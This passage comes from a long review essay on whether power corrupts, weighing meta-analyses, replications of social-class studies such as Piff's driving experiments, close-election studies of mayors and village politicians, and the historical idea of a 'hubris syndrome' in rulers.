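Wei and Jiao also found that the link between felt power and pursuing rewards was stronger in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. On the index they used to measure this acceptance, China scores 80 and the United States 40. The link was stronger by 0.004 for each extra point, or 0.16 for the gap between the two countries. They suggest that people who feel powerful can act more freely where others seldom challenge them. This is one of the few pooled results relevant to the effects of missing checks on power, but countries differ in many other ways, and the reward-seeking behaviour includes innovation as well as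 corruption.

### Reading other people

Researchers have also pooled 104 studies on whether people of higher rank perceive others more accurately. Rank included social class, dominant personality, jobs and roles in experiments. On standard tests, such as judging emotions from recordings, people of higher rank did slightly better overall. People of higher social class were better at working out what others felt, and people given a high position in an experiment remembered more of what others had said.

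On average, dominant people were neither better nor worse at reading others. Those who were dominant in a responsible and empathic way were better at it, while those who were dominant in an aggressive and selfish way were worse. Côté, Kraus and colleagues similarly found that power improved accuracy only in people who cared about others, although a dominant personality isn't the same as power.

In live conversations the result reversed, and people in the higher role read their partners less accurately. But accuracy in a conversation also depends on how clearly the other person communicates. In a 1968 experiment, members of a sorority and students hoping to join it described shapes to each other. The hopefuls understood less, which made them look like worse listeners, but outsiders who heard the recordings found that the members had described the shapes less clearly. A manager may misread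 an employee because the employee is hiding his feelings. Only three of the studies fully dealt with this problem.

If everyone around a ruler smiles out of fear, he will misjudge them even if he reads faces as well as ever. Why he misjudges them may hardly matter to his subjects. But in this case the problem is what they show him, so he might understand them again if they felt safe enough to be honest.

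Newer work on social standing hasn't resolved the disagreement. *Higher self-assessed subjective social status is associated with worse perception* reports that people who rate their own standing highly are worse at reading emotions, while *Higher social class is associated with higher contextualized emotion recognition accuracy* reports the opposite across several cultures.

### Why the results conflict

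The meta-analyses conflict most clearly on helping, where three of them differ but could all be roughly right. Sabey and colleagues link power to more helping, Zhu and colleagues find no clear effect, and Wei and Jiao estimate a slightly negative one.

The meta-analyses may not be counting the same behaviour. Wei and Jiao classified a manager's training of a struggling employee as approach, but making up for that employee's poor work as inhibition. They also counted cooperation, fair treatment, taking others' perspectives and showy acts of generosity as approach, and donations and altruism as inhibition. Four researchers sorted the behaviours and mostly agreed, but the classification still divides kind behaviour between the two categories. Power had a corrected correlation of 0.213 with the harmless approach behaviours and −0.074 with the helpful inhibition behaviours. A researcher who counted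 more of the first group as helping could easily find a positive correlation between power and helping.

How people got their power also affects what studies find. Suppose helpful employees are more likely to be promoted, so future managers average 54 on a helpfulness scale and everyone else averages 50, but being a manager then lowers helpfulness by 2 points. A survey would find that managers are 2 points more helpful than other people, while an experiment that assigned the job at random would find that it makes people 2 points less helpful. Averaging the two results would give zero, which is wrong both as a comparison of managers with other people and as an estimate of the job's effect.

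Experiments and surveys also tend to compare different people. Many experiments compare a high-power group with a low-power group, without a neutral group. An exception is work by Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall, in which a neutral group read emotions about as well as the low-power group, so high power seems to have improved accuracy there. A survey of employees instead compares people across the whole range of power, most of whom are somewhere in the middle.

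The meta-analyses overlap, so their agreement provides less confirmation than agreement among separate experiments would. Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis and the one by Zhu and colleagues both include the study by Joosten and colleagues. Wei also co-wrote two of the three meta-analyses that link power to harmful conduct. An average of many small studies can also be less trustworthy than one large study with a plan fixed in advance, and few of the studies on power are close to the size of Many Labs 3.

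## Studies that use wealth and social class in place of power

Popular accounts of the power paradox, in which people gain power through kindness and then lose that kindness, often rely on studies of the rich. Keltner co-wrote the best known of these studies. Rich people are much easier to observe than rulers, and their advantages last for years, unlike the effects of power priming. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wealthy, motivated by greed, are more likely to cheat, study finds*, rich people depend less on social bonds because they have more money, which is close to how the dependence theories describe powerful people.

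Wealth makes people less dependent on others, but it doesn't always give them power over others. A dentist who sells her practice for three million euros and retires becomes richer but loses control over the jobs of her six employees. A prison guard on a low wage has power over prisoners but little money. Most of the studies also measure social class, which combines wealth with education and job prestige, and prestige is closer to status than to power. Any link between wealth and bad conduct could also be a selection effect, if greedy people are more likely to get rich.

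### Expensive cars and a jar of sweets

In *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012) reported seven studies that all supported the claim in the title. In the first, observers hid near a four-way stop in the San Francisco Bay Area and rated the status of 274 cars from 1 to 5, based on make, age and appearance. About 12 percent of the drivers cut in front of cars that had arrived before them. According to The Journalist's Resource, the rate was nearly 30 percent for the highest-status cars and 7.7 percent for the lowest, which works out to about eight of 27 drivers and two of 26.

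In the second study, a member of the research team waited at a marked crosswalk, and 35 percent of 152 drivers failed to stop. Each step up in car status raised the odds of not stopping by about 48 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 percent to more than 100 percent. Only five cars had the lowest status rating and 13 the highest. Even a solid result could mean that drivers of higher-status cars worry less about a fine, rather than that they care less about pedestrians.

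In an experiment that people tend to remember, Piff and colleagues asked 129 Berkeley students to compare themselves with people at either the very top or the very bottom of American society, which made them feel relatively low or high in rank. An experimenter then showed them a jar of sweets meant for children in a nearby laboratory and said they could take some. Students who felt high in rank took 1.17 sweets on average, about half a sweet more than those who felt low, who took 0.60 (d = 0.57). The experiment tested the effect of feeling high in rank, and did not compare rich people with poor people. It has the same weaknesses as power priming, including the lack of a neutral group.

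One of the other studies measured cheating, and the rest relied on what people said they would do. In the cheating study, 195 adults watched a computer roll a die five times and reported the total, which affected their chances in a prize draw. The total was always 12, and 31 people reported more. People who placed themselves higher on a ten-rung ladder of social standing overstated their totals more, by about 0.2 points per rung. They also had a better opinion of greed, which statistically accounted for part of the link. In the last study, listing three benefits of greed made lower-class people about as willing as higher-class people to say they would take bribes or overcharge customers. Piff and colleagues concluded that the classes differ in their habits rather than in their capacity for wrongdoing.

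It should have looked odd that all seven studies succeeded, given their small samples and how many of the results only just reached significance. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) cites Gregory Francis's estimate that, even if all the effects were real, the chance of detecting every one was about 2 percent. This suggests that some less favourable results went unreported, or that the researchers had some freedom in how they analysed the data.

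### Attempts to repeat the studies

Researchers have repeated the driving studies several times. *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* (2023) describes two Austrian field studies that used a coding scheme for cars supplied by Piff. At a marked crosswalk, 19 percent of 374 drivers failed to stop, and a car's status did not predict which ones. At an unmarked crossing, where stopping was only a courtesy, 48 percent of 365 drivers stopped, again regardless of status. The first result is less decisive than it sounds, because its uncertainty interval runs from about the original estimate to a slight effect in the opposite direction. But *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* (2023) reports two more repeats, with plans published in advance, and neither found a link. The Austrian paper also lists three studies by other teams that found worse behaviour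 among people of higher class, so the record is mixed.

The study on the benefits of greed replicated less well. Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017), in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, ran it four times and found that praising greed barely changed the link between class and unethical behaviour. After Piff's team spotted a coding error, a *Corrigendum* by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) reversed the sign of the separate results for class but left the conclusion about greed unchanged.

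*Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025) is by far the largest test. It recruited 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India and tested 35 claims about class, of which roughly half held up. One of the 35 claims came from the fifth study in Piff and colleagues (2012), in which participants imagined hiring someone who wanted a long-term job, while knowing that the job would disappear in six months. In the original study, people of higher class were less likely to say they would tell the candidate the truth. In the new samples, they were slightly more honest in three countries, and there was no clear difference in Switzerland. The reversal was tiny in the United States and France (β = −0.03 in both) and larger in India (−0.12), but many participants in India rushed through the questionnaire.

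Batruch and colleagues' work is unusually relevant to power because one of their nine measures of class was the sense of power, assessed with statements such as "I think I have a great deal of power". For three-quarters of the claims, the conclusion was the same on at least seven of the nine measures. In three of the four countries, people of higher class felt more entitled and were more narcissistic. Yet with the countries pooled, higher class was associated with more compassion on eight of the nine measures. People with a high opinion of themselves may also overrate their own compassion, so this is weak evidence that people of higher class are kinder. It does suggest that people can feel entitled to more than others without becoming indifferent to them.

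### Large surveys of giving and helping

Korndörfer and colleagues used existing national and international surveys, some with more than 30,000 respondents. People of higher class were more likely to give to charity, gave a larger share of their household income, volunteered more and helped others more in everyday life. In an economic game with 1,421 players, they were more trusting and more trustworthy towards a stranger. The difference varied in size with the country and the measure of class, but people of higher class were never less helpful.

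Piff and colleagues had cited survey data showing that richer American households give a smaller share of their income. Both findings can be correct, because such figures often leave out households that give nothing. Korndörfer and colleagues mention an American analysis in which donors with an average income of about $10,500 gave 4.3 percent of it and those with an average of about $158,000 gave 2.1 percent. If 20 percent of poor households and 70 percent of rich ones donated, the average across all households would be 0.86 percent for the poor (0.20 × 4.3) and 1.47 percent for the rich (0.70 × 2.1), reversing the ranking.

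These surveys can't show that the rich are better people. Losing 2 percent of a small income may mean a week without heating, while a rich household might not notice losing the same share. Respondents may also exaggerate their good deeds, and the rich might do so more than others.

### Misdelivered envelopes

*Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) describes a field experiment designed to get around both problems. The researchers chose 180 rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor households, with about €27,000, in a Dutch city. An experimenter in the mail company's uniform put an envelope addressed to somebody else through each household's letterbox. The envelope was partly see-through and held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and a gift of €5 or €20. The households did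 not know they were in an experiment, and returning the envelope took only a few minutes.

The gift was cash in half the envelopes and a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use in the other half. A household gained nothing by keeping the card, so a need for money couldn't explain keeping it.

| Gift in the envelope | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
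| Cash | 77% | 28% |
| Bank-transfer card | 86% | 48% |

Poor households were 20 percentage points more likely to return the card than the cash, which suggests that some of them kept the cash because they needed it. Their chance of returning an envelope also fell by about 8 percentage points with each week since payday, while rich households' chance didn't change. Poverty seemed to matter indirectly too, perhaps because people who are working out how to pay for food until payday don't get round to posting a stranger's letter.

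After allowing for these pressures and for the distance to a mailbox, Andreoni and colleagues still estimated a gap of 31 points for the card just after payday. They couldn't tell whether education, social standing or something else produced it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017) used the same experiment but reported no difference in how much rich and poor cared about others once they had adjusted for need. In both versions, the rich were not more selfish. Whether they were kinder depends on how fully the adjustments account for what it is like to be poor.

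In a further test, the researchers offered other households €20 to post an envelope, supposedly for a study of the mail. Poor households posted 60 percent of the envelopes and rich ones 69 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Rich households were less willing to post a letter for €20 than to forward a grandfather's gift for nothing, which makes their forwarding of the gift look more like real consideration.

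*Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* compared suburbs by how often people passed on letters that weren't theirs. Helping rose with residents' education and type of occupation but was not consistently related to their economic resources. The envelope experiment may therefore reflect schooling more than wealth, which would make it even further from a test of power.

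### Taking from one person to benefit three

A ruler often has to decide who will lose so that others can gain. Côté, Piff and Willer studied a small version of this choice in 2013, in an online experiment with 91 Americans. *Two replications of an investigation on empathy and utilitarian judgement* (Babcock, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. Each participant could take up to five "experiment dollars", which were really raffle tickets, from one member of a group. Every dollar taken gave two dollars to each of three other members, six in total. The participant got nothing either way.

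Richer participants took more from the loser, about $0.27 more for each step up in income band. But income no longer made a clear difference when participants first had to imagine how the loser felt and write about it. Côté and colleagues inferred that richer people make such choices partly because they feel less for the person who loses money. This would be encouraging if it applied to rulers, because it would mean that they can still feel concern and that a prompt could bring it out.

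Babcock and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, with plans registered in advance. The number to compare is how much the writing task changed the effect of income:

| Experiment | Participants | Change in the effect of income |
|---|---|---|
| Côté and colleagues | 91 | −0.34 |
| First repeat | 226 | −0.02 |
| Second repeat | 295 | −0.24 |

The first repeat failed and the second succeeded, but the difference between their results could be due to chance. Averaging all three experiments gives −0.20, with an interval from −0.34 to −0.05. But that average includes the original study, whose result publication bias may have inflated. The two repeats alone give −0.14, which is not quite statistically significant. The effect may well exist, but it is probably smaller than the original estimate.

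The link between class and this kind of choice also depends on how researchers measure class. Batruch and colleagues asked people whether they would push a stranger in front of a trolley to save five workmen. Those who felt they had plenty of resources were more willing to push the stranger, but those with higher incomes and more education were less willing. A willingness to sacrifice one person for several isn't necessarily callous, since somebody who vividly pictured all four group members might still take the loser's raffle tickets.

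### Lottery winners

Lotteries come closest to handing out wealth at random. People choose whether to buy tickets, but among those who play, who wins and how much depends on luck. If people change after winning, greed or talent can't easily explain it.

Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006), in *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution*, surveyed American lottery winners. Those who had won more were more hostile to inheritance taxes and slightly more hostile to redistribution, but their broader views on inequality were much the same. Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, compared British lottery winners' political views before and after their wins. The winners tended to move towards right-wing parties and become less egalitarian, and larger wins produced larger shifts.

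Money probably changes some attitudes in ways that suit the person who has it, much as a ruler might come to believe that he deserves his position. But a lottery winner who now opposes inheritance tax may only want to leave more to her children, and she might still drive a sick neighbour to hospital. Donations are hard to interpret too, because a winner has more to give. Losing friends wouldn't show that she had become colder either, since the friends may have started asking for money.

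### What carries over to power

The studies of expensive cars and the jar of sweets should not count as evidence that power corrupts. The driving results have mostly failed to replicate in larger samples, the sweets experiment did not change participants' wealth, and neither study involved control over another person. The broader claim that rich people are less generous has even weaker support, since large surveys and the envelope experiment suggest the opposite.

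These findings don't rule out that power reduces empathy or moral behavior. The households in the Dutch experiment had no authority over the grandfather or his grandson. In Bendahan and colleagues' payment game, leaders decided what their followers earned, and more power made them more selfish. A better test would compare equally rich people with and without control over others, such as employers of live-in servants and people who clean their own houses.

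The findings on wealth count against a simple version of the dependence theories, in which people stop being considerate once they need others less. Dutch families with €2.5 million need their neighbours less than families with €27,000 do, yet they were more likely to forward a stranger's letter. But rich Dutch families still live under laws they didn't write, and they may have learned considerate habits at school or from their parents. They are also much less independent than a dictator, because they rely on courts, doctors and the police to treat them fairly.

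## Studies of elected officials

Elected officials control public money and services for years at a time, so their power is much closer to a ruler's than the power an essay task or a large bank balance gives. But selection effects are a serious problem, because politicians sought power, parties backed them and voters chose them. Researchers cannot choose mayors at random, as Bendahan and colleagues could choose leaders in a laboratory.

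### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

Researchers can get close to random assignment by studying very close elections. If one candidate for mayor gets 5,010 votes and the other gets 4,990, rain in one neighbourhood could have changed the result. Across hundreds of such races, the winners and losers should have been about equally honest, ambitious and rich on election day, and also similar in ways that nobody measured. If the two groups differ four years later, holding office is the likely cause.

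The losers show roughly what would have happened to the winners without power. In the invented example about care for others, the people who narrowly lost still fell from 45 to 43.

Bastos (2025), in *The Private Gains from Political Office*, used this design to test whether Brazilian mayors get richer because they hold office. Each candidate has a margin of victory, which is positive for winners and negative for losers. The effect of office is the jump in the outcome where the margin crosses zero:

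effect of office = average for candidates who barely won − average for candidates who barely lost

Researchers who compare narrow winners with narrow losers have to decide how close a race must be to count. Bastos had 3,073 candidates within 5 percentage points of the cutoff for winning, but only 653 within 1 point. With a narrower band, the candidates are more similar, but there are fewer of them, so the estimate is less precise. Bastos therefore tried several bands and checked whether winners and losers had started out alike. Across all races, winners had declared 18 percent more wealth than runners-up before the election. In races decided by less than 5 points, the gap was 5.3 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

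Even when the design works, it provides little evidence about politicians who win by forty points or whom nobody dares to oppose. It also measures the combined effect of everything that comes with winning rather than losing, including the salary, the flattery and the loser's disappointment.

### Returning favours in Zambia

In *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, Enemark and colleagues (2016) studied Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an earlier election. The politicians played games that measured reciprocity, the habit of repaying people for how they have treated you. Holding office increased reciprocity. Because the elections were so close, earlier differences between winners and losers can't easily explain the result.

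The trust game is a common way to measure reciprocity. One player gets 100 rupees and can send some of it to a stranger, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. If she sends 50, the stranger receives 150 and can return any amount. If he returns 75, she ends up with 125 and he keeps 75. He would make more by returning nothing, so the amount he returns shows how far he repays trust, though it may also reflect generosity.

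The Zambian result is good evidence that holding office changes how people behave, but the change isn't obviously for the worse. A councillor who returns favours may press for a clinic in the village that repaired the road, but she may also give the building contract to the man who paid for her campaign. Enemark and colleagues point out that reciprocity underlies bribery, lobbying and bargaining between legislators.

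In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues had local leaders and citizens in northern Mozambique play a game that allowed bribes. Citizens sent bribes to leaders whom the researchers had observed taking community money, and those leaders were likely to return the favour. An ordinary trust game captured part of this behaviour. That makes sense, because a citizen who pays a bribe has to trust the official, and can't go to court if the official keeps the money and does nothing.

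Reciprocity is also different from empathic concern. An official can repay every favour and still ignore someone who has nothing to offer in return. Politicians may learn to reciprocate because they keep needing one another's votes and help. If so, a ruler who needed nobody would have less reason to learn it.

### A coin flip for Spanish mayors

Janezic and Gallego (2020) tested whether politicians would lie for a small reward. They surveyed 816 Spanish mayors and offered them a personalised report on the results. To get it, each mayor had to flip a coin and say that it landed heads.

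The researchers couldn't tell whether any one mayor had lied, but they knew that about half the coins should have landed on heads. Suppose 60 out of 100 mayors report heads. About 50 really got heads, so about 10 of the 50 who got tails must have lied, or one in five. In general, if nobody lies to avoid the report:

share who lie when they get tails = 2 × share reporting heads − 1

Janezic and Gallego found that a large proportion of the mayors had lied. Women and men were equally likely to lie, but members of the two major parties lied more than others. The major parties may attract or promote more dishonest people, or teach their members to lie. Their mayors may also have wanted the report more.

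Mayors who told the truth were less likely to win re-election. This finding needs some caution because reported coin flips only roughly separate honest mayors from dishonest ones. In the example, the 60 mayors who report heads include 10 who lied, 10 who would have lied but actually got heads, and 40 who would have told the truth either way. If 75 percent of the dishonest mayors and 60 percent of the honest ones win again, the re-election rate will be 65 percent among those who report heads and 60 percent among those who report tails. The real gap of 15 points shrinks to 5, which chance could easily produce or hide, even in a survey of several hundred people.

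If the link is real, it is evidence about selection more than about change in individual mayors. Janezic and Gallego tested only sitting mayors, so they couldn't compare them with losing candidates or with themselves before they took office. Elections could make the group more dishonest even if no individual changed. With the same invented rates, 20 of the 100 mayors are dishonest at the start. After one election, 15 dishonest and 48 honest mayors remain, so about 24 percent are dishonest. After a second, about 28 percent are. Someone who compared new mayors with veterans might wrongly conclude that office had corrupted the veterans.

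### Dishonesty after a term in office

*Time in Office and the Changing Gender Gap in Dishonesty* (Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues, 2021) compared newcomers with veterans among 400 village politicians in the Indian state of West Bengal. Each village council there serves about 10,000 people and decides how to spend money on things such as roads, sanitation and irrigation. The 195 newcomers had just won their first seat, but they hadn't yet taken office or attended an orientation session because disputes had delayed the official election results. The other 205 politicians had served before, and most were about to leave office.

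Each politician threw a die 30 times in private and received five rupees for every six reported. Honest politicians should average five sixes each. Cheating on this task seems to be related to cheating outside it. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite a study of Indian milkmen in which those who cheated more at dice also added more water to their milk.

| | Sixes reported by newcomers | Sixes reported by veterans | Difference after adjustment |
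|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Men | 7.9 | 7.9 | 1.0 |

The last column adjusts for differences in age, schooling, land, party and other characteristics. Newcomers already claimed nearly three sixes too many before their first day of work, so holding office can't explain most of the cheating. Among women, though, veterans cheated clearly more than newcomers. The adjusted difference was worth about 12 rupees, or less than 20 US cents at the time.

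Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that the gap between the sexes changes with experience. New women reported about one six fewer than new men after adjustment, while veteran women reported slightly more than veteran men, but either gap could be due to chance. The researchers also report that women changed significantly more than men, but the difference was 1.3 sixes, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.7 to 3.3, so men may have changed as much as women.

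The study compared different people, and the veterans differed from the newcomers in more than their time in office. For example, 22 percent of the veteran women belonged to the Left Front, the alliance that had governed the state until 2011, compared with 1 percent of the new women. A survival effect like the one in the Spanish example is a less likely explanation, since most of the veterans had lost their seats or chosen not to stand again, and leaving out the 44 who had won again didn't change the results. Politicians on their way out might instead cheat because they have little left to lose, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found no support for a link with political ambition.

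The researchers think the best explanation is that women became more willing to take risks with experience in office. In another game, the politicians could invest any part of 100 rupees in a gamble with an even chance of tripling the money or losing it. New women invested about 9 rupees less than new men, while veteran women invested about as much as veteran men. The pattern came mainly from politicians without relatives in politics. If fear had kept the new women honest and experience reduced that fear, experience would have removed a restraint rather than changed their values. However, nobody watched the dice, so cheating carried little risk, and this explanation works only if the women suspected that somebody might find out.

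The results on generosity are more relevant to whether human nature limits how far power can reduce concern for others. Each politician also received 100 rupees and could give any part of it to an anonymous person. After adjustment, veteran women gave 0.3 rupees less than new women, and veteran men gave 0.5 rupees more than new men. The confidence intervals extend to about 8 rupees in either direction, so a large fall in generosity is unlikely. Veterans also didn't return less money in the trust game. The Zambian result might lead us to expect them to return more, but they didn't clearly do so. It therefore seems that politicians can become more dishonest without caring less about others, at least when acting on that concern costs a few rupees and the term lasts five years.

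Veterans also condemned corruption more strongly. One question asked whether a politician could accept a small gift from a schoolteacher in exchange for approving a welfare card without proper documents. Veteran men were 12 percentage points more likely than new men to object, and veteran women 8 points more likely than new women. Since veteran women also cheated more at dice, this looks like the hypocrisy that Lammers and colleagues described. But after years in politics, veterans may just have learned which answers sound right.

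Experience in office doesn't always seem to make government worse. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite Indian research from 2017 that found more administrative lapses and leakage of public money in villages run by women than in villages run by men, but only during the leaders' first year in charge. New leaders may not know how to run a programme or spot someone else stealing from it, so bad results needn't come from bad motives.

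### Wealth gains among Brazilian mayors

A Brazilian mayor has many more chances to steal than a player in a dice game. According to Bastos, the average mayor oversees about $25 million in federal transfers over a four-year term. In one town, the mayor spent around 70,000 reais of public money on a rural electrification project that benefited his own farm. In another, officials posted the calls for bids on school lunch contracts an hour before the deadline, and the mayor's brother won 12 of the 16 contracts.

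Candidates have to declare their wealth when they register for an election, so Bastos could measure how much it grew between one election and the next. On average, the wealth of narrow winners and narrow losers grew at nearly the same rate, about 11 or 12 percent a year in most comparisons. When Bastos compared only winners and losers from the same race, he found some sign that mayors' wealth grew an extra 4 or 5 percentage points a year, but only in two of six versions of the analysis.

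The average hid large differences between towns. Bastos divided them by an official index of institutional quality, which covered oversight councils, finances and management, and separately by whether they had a local radio station. These are the estimates from one of the main analyses:

| Type of town | Mayors' wealth growth per year | Runners-up's wealth growth per year | Difference in points |
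|---|---|---|---|
| Weak institutions | 10.7% | 3.2% | 7.5 |
| Strong institutions | 7.0% | 10.6% | −3.6 |
| No local radio station | 12.2% | 6.1% | 6.1 |
| Local radio station | 3.2% | 5.5% | −2.3 |

If the rates in the first row compound, a mayor who starts with 100,000 reais has about 150,000 after four years, while the runner-up has about 113,000. In other versions of the analysis, the gain in towns with weak institutions was as high as 10.5 points a year. In the simplest version, which compared averages within 5 points of the cutoff, the gain was 3.1 points in those towns and 2.0 in towns without radio, and neither was clearly above zero.

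Bastos concludes that accountability restrains mayors, and the radio results fit this well. Runners-up got richer at about the same rate whether or not their town had a radio station, but mayors gained much more in towns without one. The results for institutions are harder to interpret. Mayors in weakly governed towns got richer only somewhat faster than mayors elsewhere, and the gap between mayors and runners-up was wider there mostly because runners-up did badly. Perhaps those towns offer few ways to make money outside politics, or mayors steer business away from their rivals. Office would still be more valuable in such places, but not mainly because mayors took more.

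The contrast between towns could also arise because voters who insist on good institutions choose more honest mayors. Bastos found that mayors in the two kinds of town were broadly similar in education, age and other observable traits, and the index dates from 1999, so these mayors hadn't created the institutions that constrained them. This makes it more likely that the institutions restrained the mayors, but a university degree is weak evidence of honesty. Radio stations and oversight councils also weren't randomly assigned to towns, and comparing close elections can't correct for that.

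The declarations have gaps as well. Bastos could see later wealth only for candidates who ran again, so the data omit mayors who made a fortune and retired. Declarations include most houses and cars but often leave out bank accounts. A mayor under scrutiny might also put a farm in his cousin's name. If so, local radio would partly lead mayors to hide their gains.

Studies elsewhere found similar results. Berg (2020), in *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*, compared Swedish local candidates who narrowly won a seat with candidates from the same party who narrowly missed one. The winners made no financial gain from office in the short or long run. In India, according to research that Bastos cites, the wealth of state politicians grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than that of runners-up, and the gains were larger in more corrupt states. Experienced Indian politicians gained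 much more than new ones, who gained little or nothing. The experienced politicians may have grown greedier, but they may also have learned how to profit from office, or kept their seats because they were good at profiting from them.

The wealth studies suggest that a politician's conduct depends a good deal on who is watching. This supports the view that power removes restraints more than the view that it steadily corrupts values, because corrupted values should also show up in well-run towns. A mayor who steals for four years may still come to feel entitled to the money, but declarations of wealth can't show whether he does, or whether he cares about the people his conduct affects.

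### Voters, courts and rivals

None of these researchers measured the same politicians' empathy, personality or attitudes before and after they took office. The West Bengal newcomers would be a good starting point, because Chaudhuri and colleagues tested them just before they began. A researcher could test them again after a full term, along with candidates who narrowly lost, and add a measure of empathic concern. Testing both groups again after the winners left office would show whether any lost concern came back.

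Even that study would describe people whose power had limits. Brazilian mayors can serve only two consecutive terms, and a false declaration of wealth can mean up to five years in prison. The village politicians in West Bengal faced intense competition between parties. In a laboratory study, Dalmia, Drazen and Ozbay found that wanting to be re-elected may limit how much leaders reward the voters who put them in office, though it doesn't stop them entirely.

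Bastos's results suggest that officials take more as oversight weakens, but the results don't cover anyone who controls the courts, the auditors and the counting of votes. Even a mayor in a town with no radio station and a weak oversight council still has to face federal auditors, and perhaps a narrowly defeated rival who wants to expose him. A ruler without those checks might take far more than any mayor. He might also stop stealing in the ordinary sense, because someone who already controls the whole treasury doesn't need to rig contracts.

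## The historical record of rulers with few checks

Some kings and dictators ruled for decades without the auditors and rivals that even the least supervised Brazilian mayor has to worry about. But nobody gave them power at random or measured beforehand how much they cared about other people, so a biographer can establish that a tyrant was cruel without learning whether ruling made him so.

Historians can better isolate the effect of power by comparing the same ruler early and late in office. This holds his upbringing constant, though his age, his health and the events around him all change. They can also compare how one ruler treated the people of two countries at the same time, which holds his age and health constant too. Comparing secure rulers with rulers who might lose power at any moment helps separate the effects of power from those of fear, but the two groups may have differed in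 character to begin with.

### The hubris syndrome

David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, thought that long periods of power change some leaders in a recognisable way, which he called the hubris syndrome. In 2009 he and Jonathan Davidson proposed criteria for it, based on a century of US presidents and British prime ministers. Russell (2011), in *Psychiatry and politicians*, lists the 14 behaviours. Nine of them are:

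- seeing the world as a place for self-glorification
- acting mainly to improve one's image
- caring too much about presentation
- speaking with messianic zeal
- excessive self-confidence
- contempt for others
- feeling accountable only to history or God
- losing contact with reality
- incompetence in the details of policy

The other five, which are not among the standard criteria for personality disorders, are identifying oneself with the nation, using the royal "we", being certain of vindication by history or God, acting restlessly and impulsively, and letting moral conviction override cost and practicality. A leader has the syndrome if, after holding substantial power for some time, he shows at least three of the 14, including at least one of these five. Owen and Davidson exclude anyone with a history of major depression.

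A leader can meet these criteria without caring any less about other people. Contempt is the only one of the 14 that directly describes an attitude to others, and 230 of the 280 qualifying combinations of three criteria do not include it. In *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, Selten (2023) proposes redefining the syndrome as a marked increase in rashness and in "dissociality", meaning disregard for others' rights and feelings. But the only dissocial trait his definition requires is grandiosity, which a ruler can have while still caring about his people.

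Owen relied heavily on the examples of George W. Bush and Tony Blair, particularly their failure to plan for the aftermath of invading Iraq. Russell thought those events too recent to judge and preferred the examples of David Lloyd George and Richard Nixon. Lloyd George led Britain's wartime coalition largely by conciliation, but by 1921 he was interfering in his ministers' work and had grown fond of international conferences. Russell's source for this change is Lord Beaverbrook, a newspaper owner who had backed the revolt against Lloyd George and published his account four decades later. It is less clear that Nixon changed, because Russell describes him as a suspicious loner prone to anxiety, depression and heavy drinking, and much of that may have been true before he became president.

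If power only removes restraints, leaders should return to their earlier behaviour soon after leaving office. Owen and Davidson expected hubris syndrome to fade, and Nixon regained some respect as an elder statesman. Selten reports anecdotes of leaders who remained incapable of self-criticism, but knows of no systematic study of what happens to leaders after they leave office.

### Objections to diagnosis from biography

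Freedman (2011), in *Mental states and political decisions*, asks how anyone could tell when self-confidence becomes "excessive". Margaret Thatcher gambled on retaking the Falkland Islands in 1982 and won. Had she lost, he suggests, people would still be debating her recklessness. A biographer who knows how a decision turned out can easily call the same trait courage or hubris, depending on the result.

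Freedman also questions whether illness explains John F. Kennedy's decisions. Kennedy mishandled the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in April 1961 but managed the Cuban Missile Crisis well 18 months later. Russell credits better medical treatment for the improvement, while Freedman thinks Kennedy had learned to question the advice of his generals and intelligence officers. Under either explanation, Kennedy's judgment improved in office.

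Psychiatrists have an ethical objection too. *It is acceptable for mental health professionals to propose a diagnosis*, a debate article, describes how psychiatrists speculated about the mental health of Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964. The American Psychiatric Association responded by calling it unethical to give a professional opinion on someone without examining them. Hubristic leaders are unlikely to agree to an examination, as Selten admits, so researchers can't easily check whether two psychiatrists would reach the same diagnosis. He suggests following successful young politicians over time, which would also record what they were like before they had much power.

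### Changes in how leaders speak

Speeches avoid some of these problems because they are available from every stage of a career and don't require the leader's cooperation. Earlier research had found that Thatcher and Blair said "we" more often, relative to "I", in periods when they showed other signs of hubris. *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (Magyari, Pléh and Forgács, 2022) looked for the same change in 454 mostly unscripted remarks by four Hungarian prime ministers. Two of them, Viktor Orbán and Ferenc Gyurcsány, served more than one term. Hungarian verbs also show whether the subject is "I" or "we", so the researchers could count verbs as well as pronouns.

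| Prime minister and term | "We" as a share of first-person pronouns | "We" as a share of first-person verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Gyurcsány, 2004–2006 | 23% | 30% |
| Gyurcsány, 2006–2009 | 54% | 45% |
| Orbán, 1998–2002 | 42% | 32% |
| Orbán, 2010–2014 | 57% | 46% |
| Orbán, 2014–2018 | 54% | 40% |

Gyurcsány and Orbán both said "we" more in their second terms. Gyurcsány's figures are shaky because there are only 26 pronouns from his first term, about six of them "we". Orbán's share of "we" fell slightly in his third term, so it did not keep growing with his years in office.

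The use of "we" is also a doubtful measure of hubris here. Orbán returned in 2010 with more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, and a prime minister in a second term has a government's record to defend, so "we" may have meant the party or the cabinet. A leader who says "we" might even be sharing the credit. The researchers also did not measure how much either man cared about other people.

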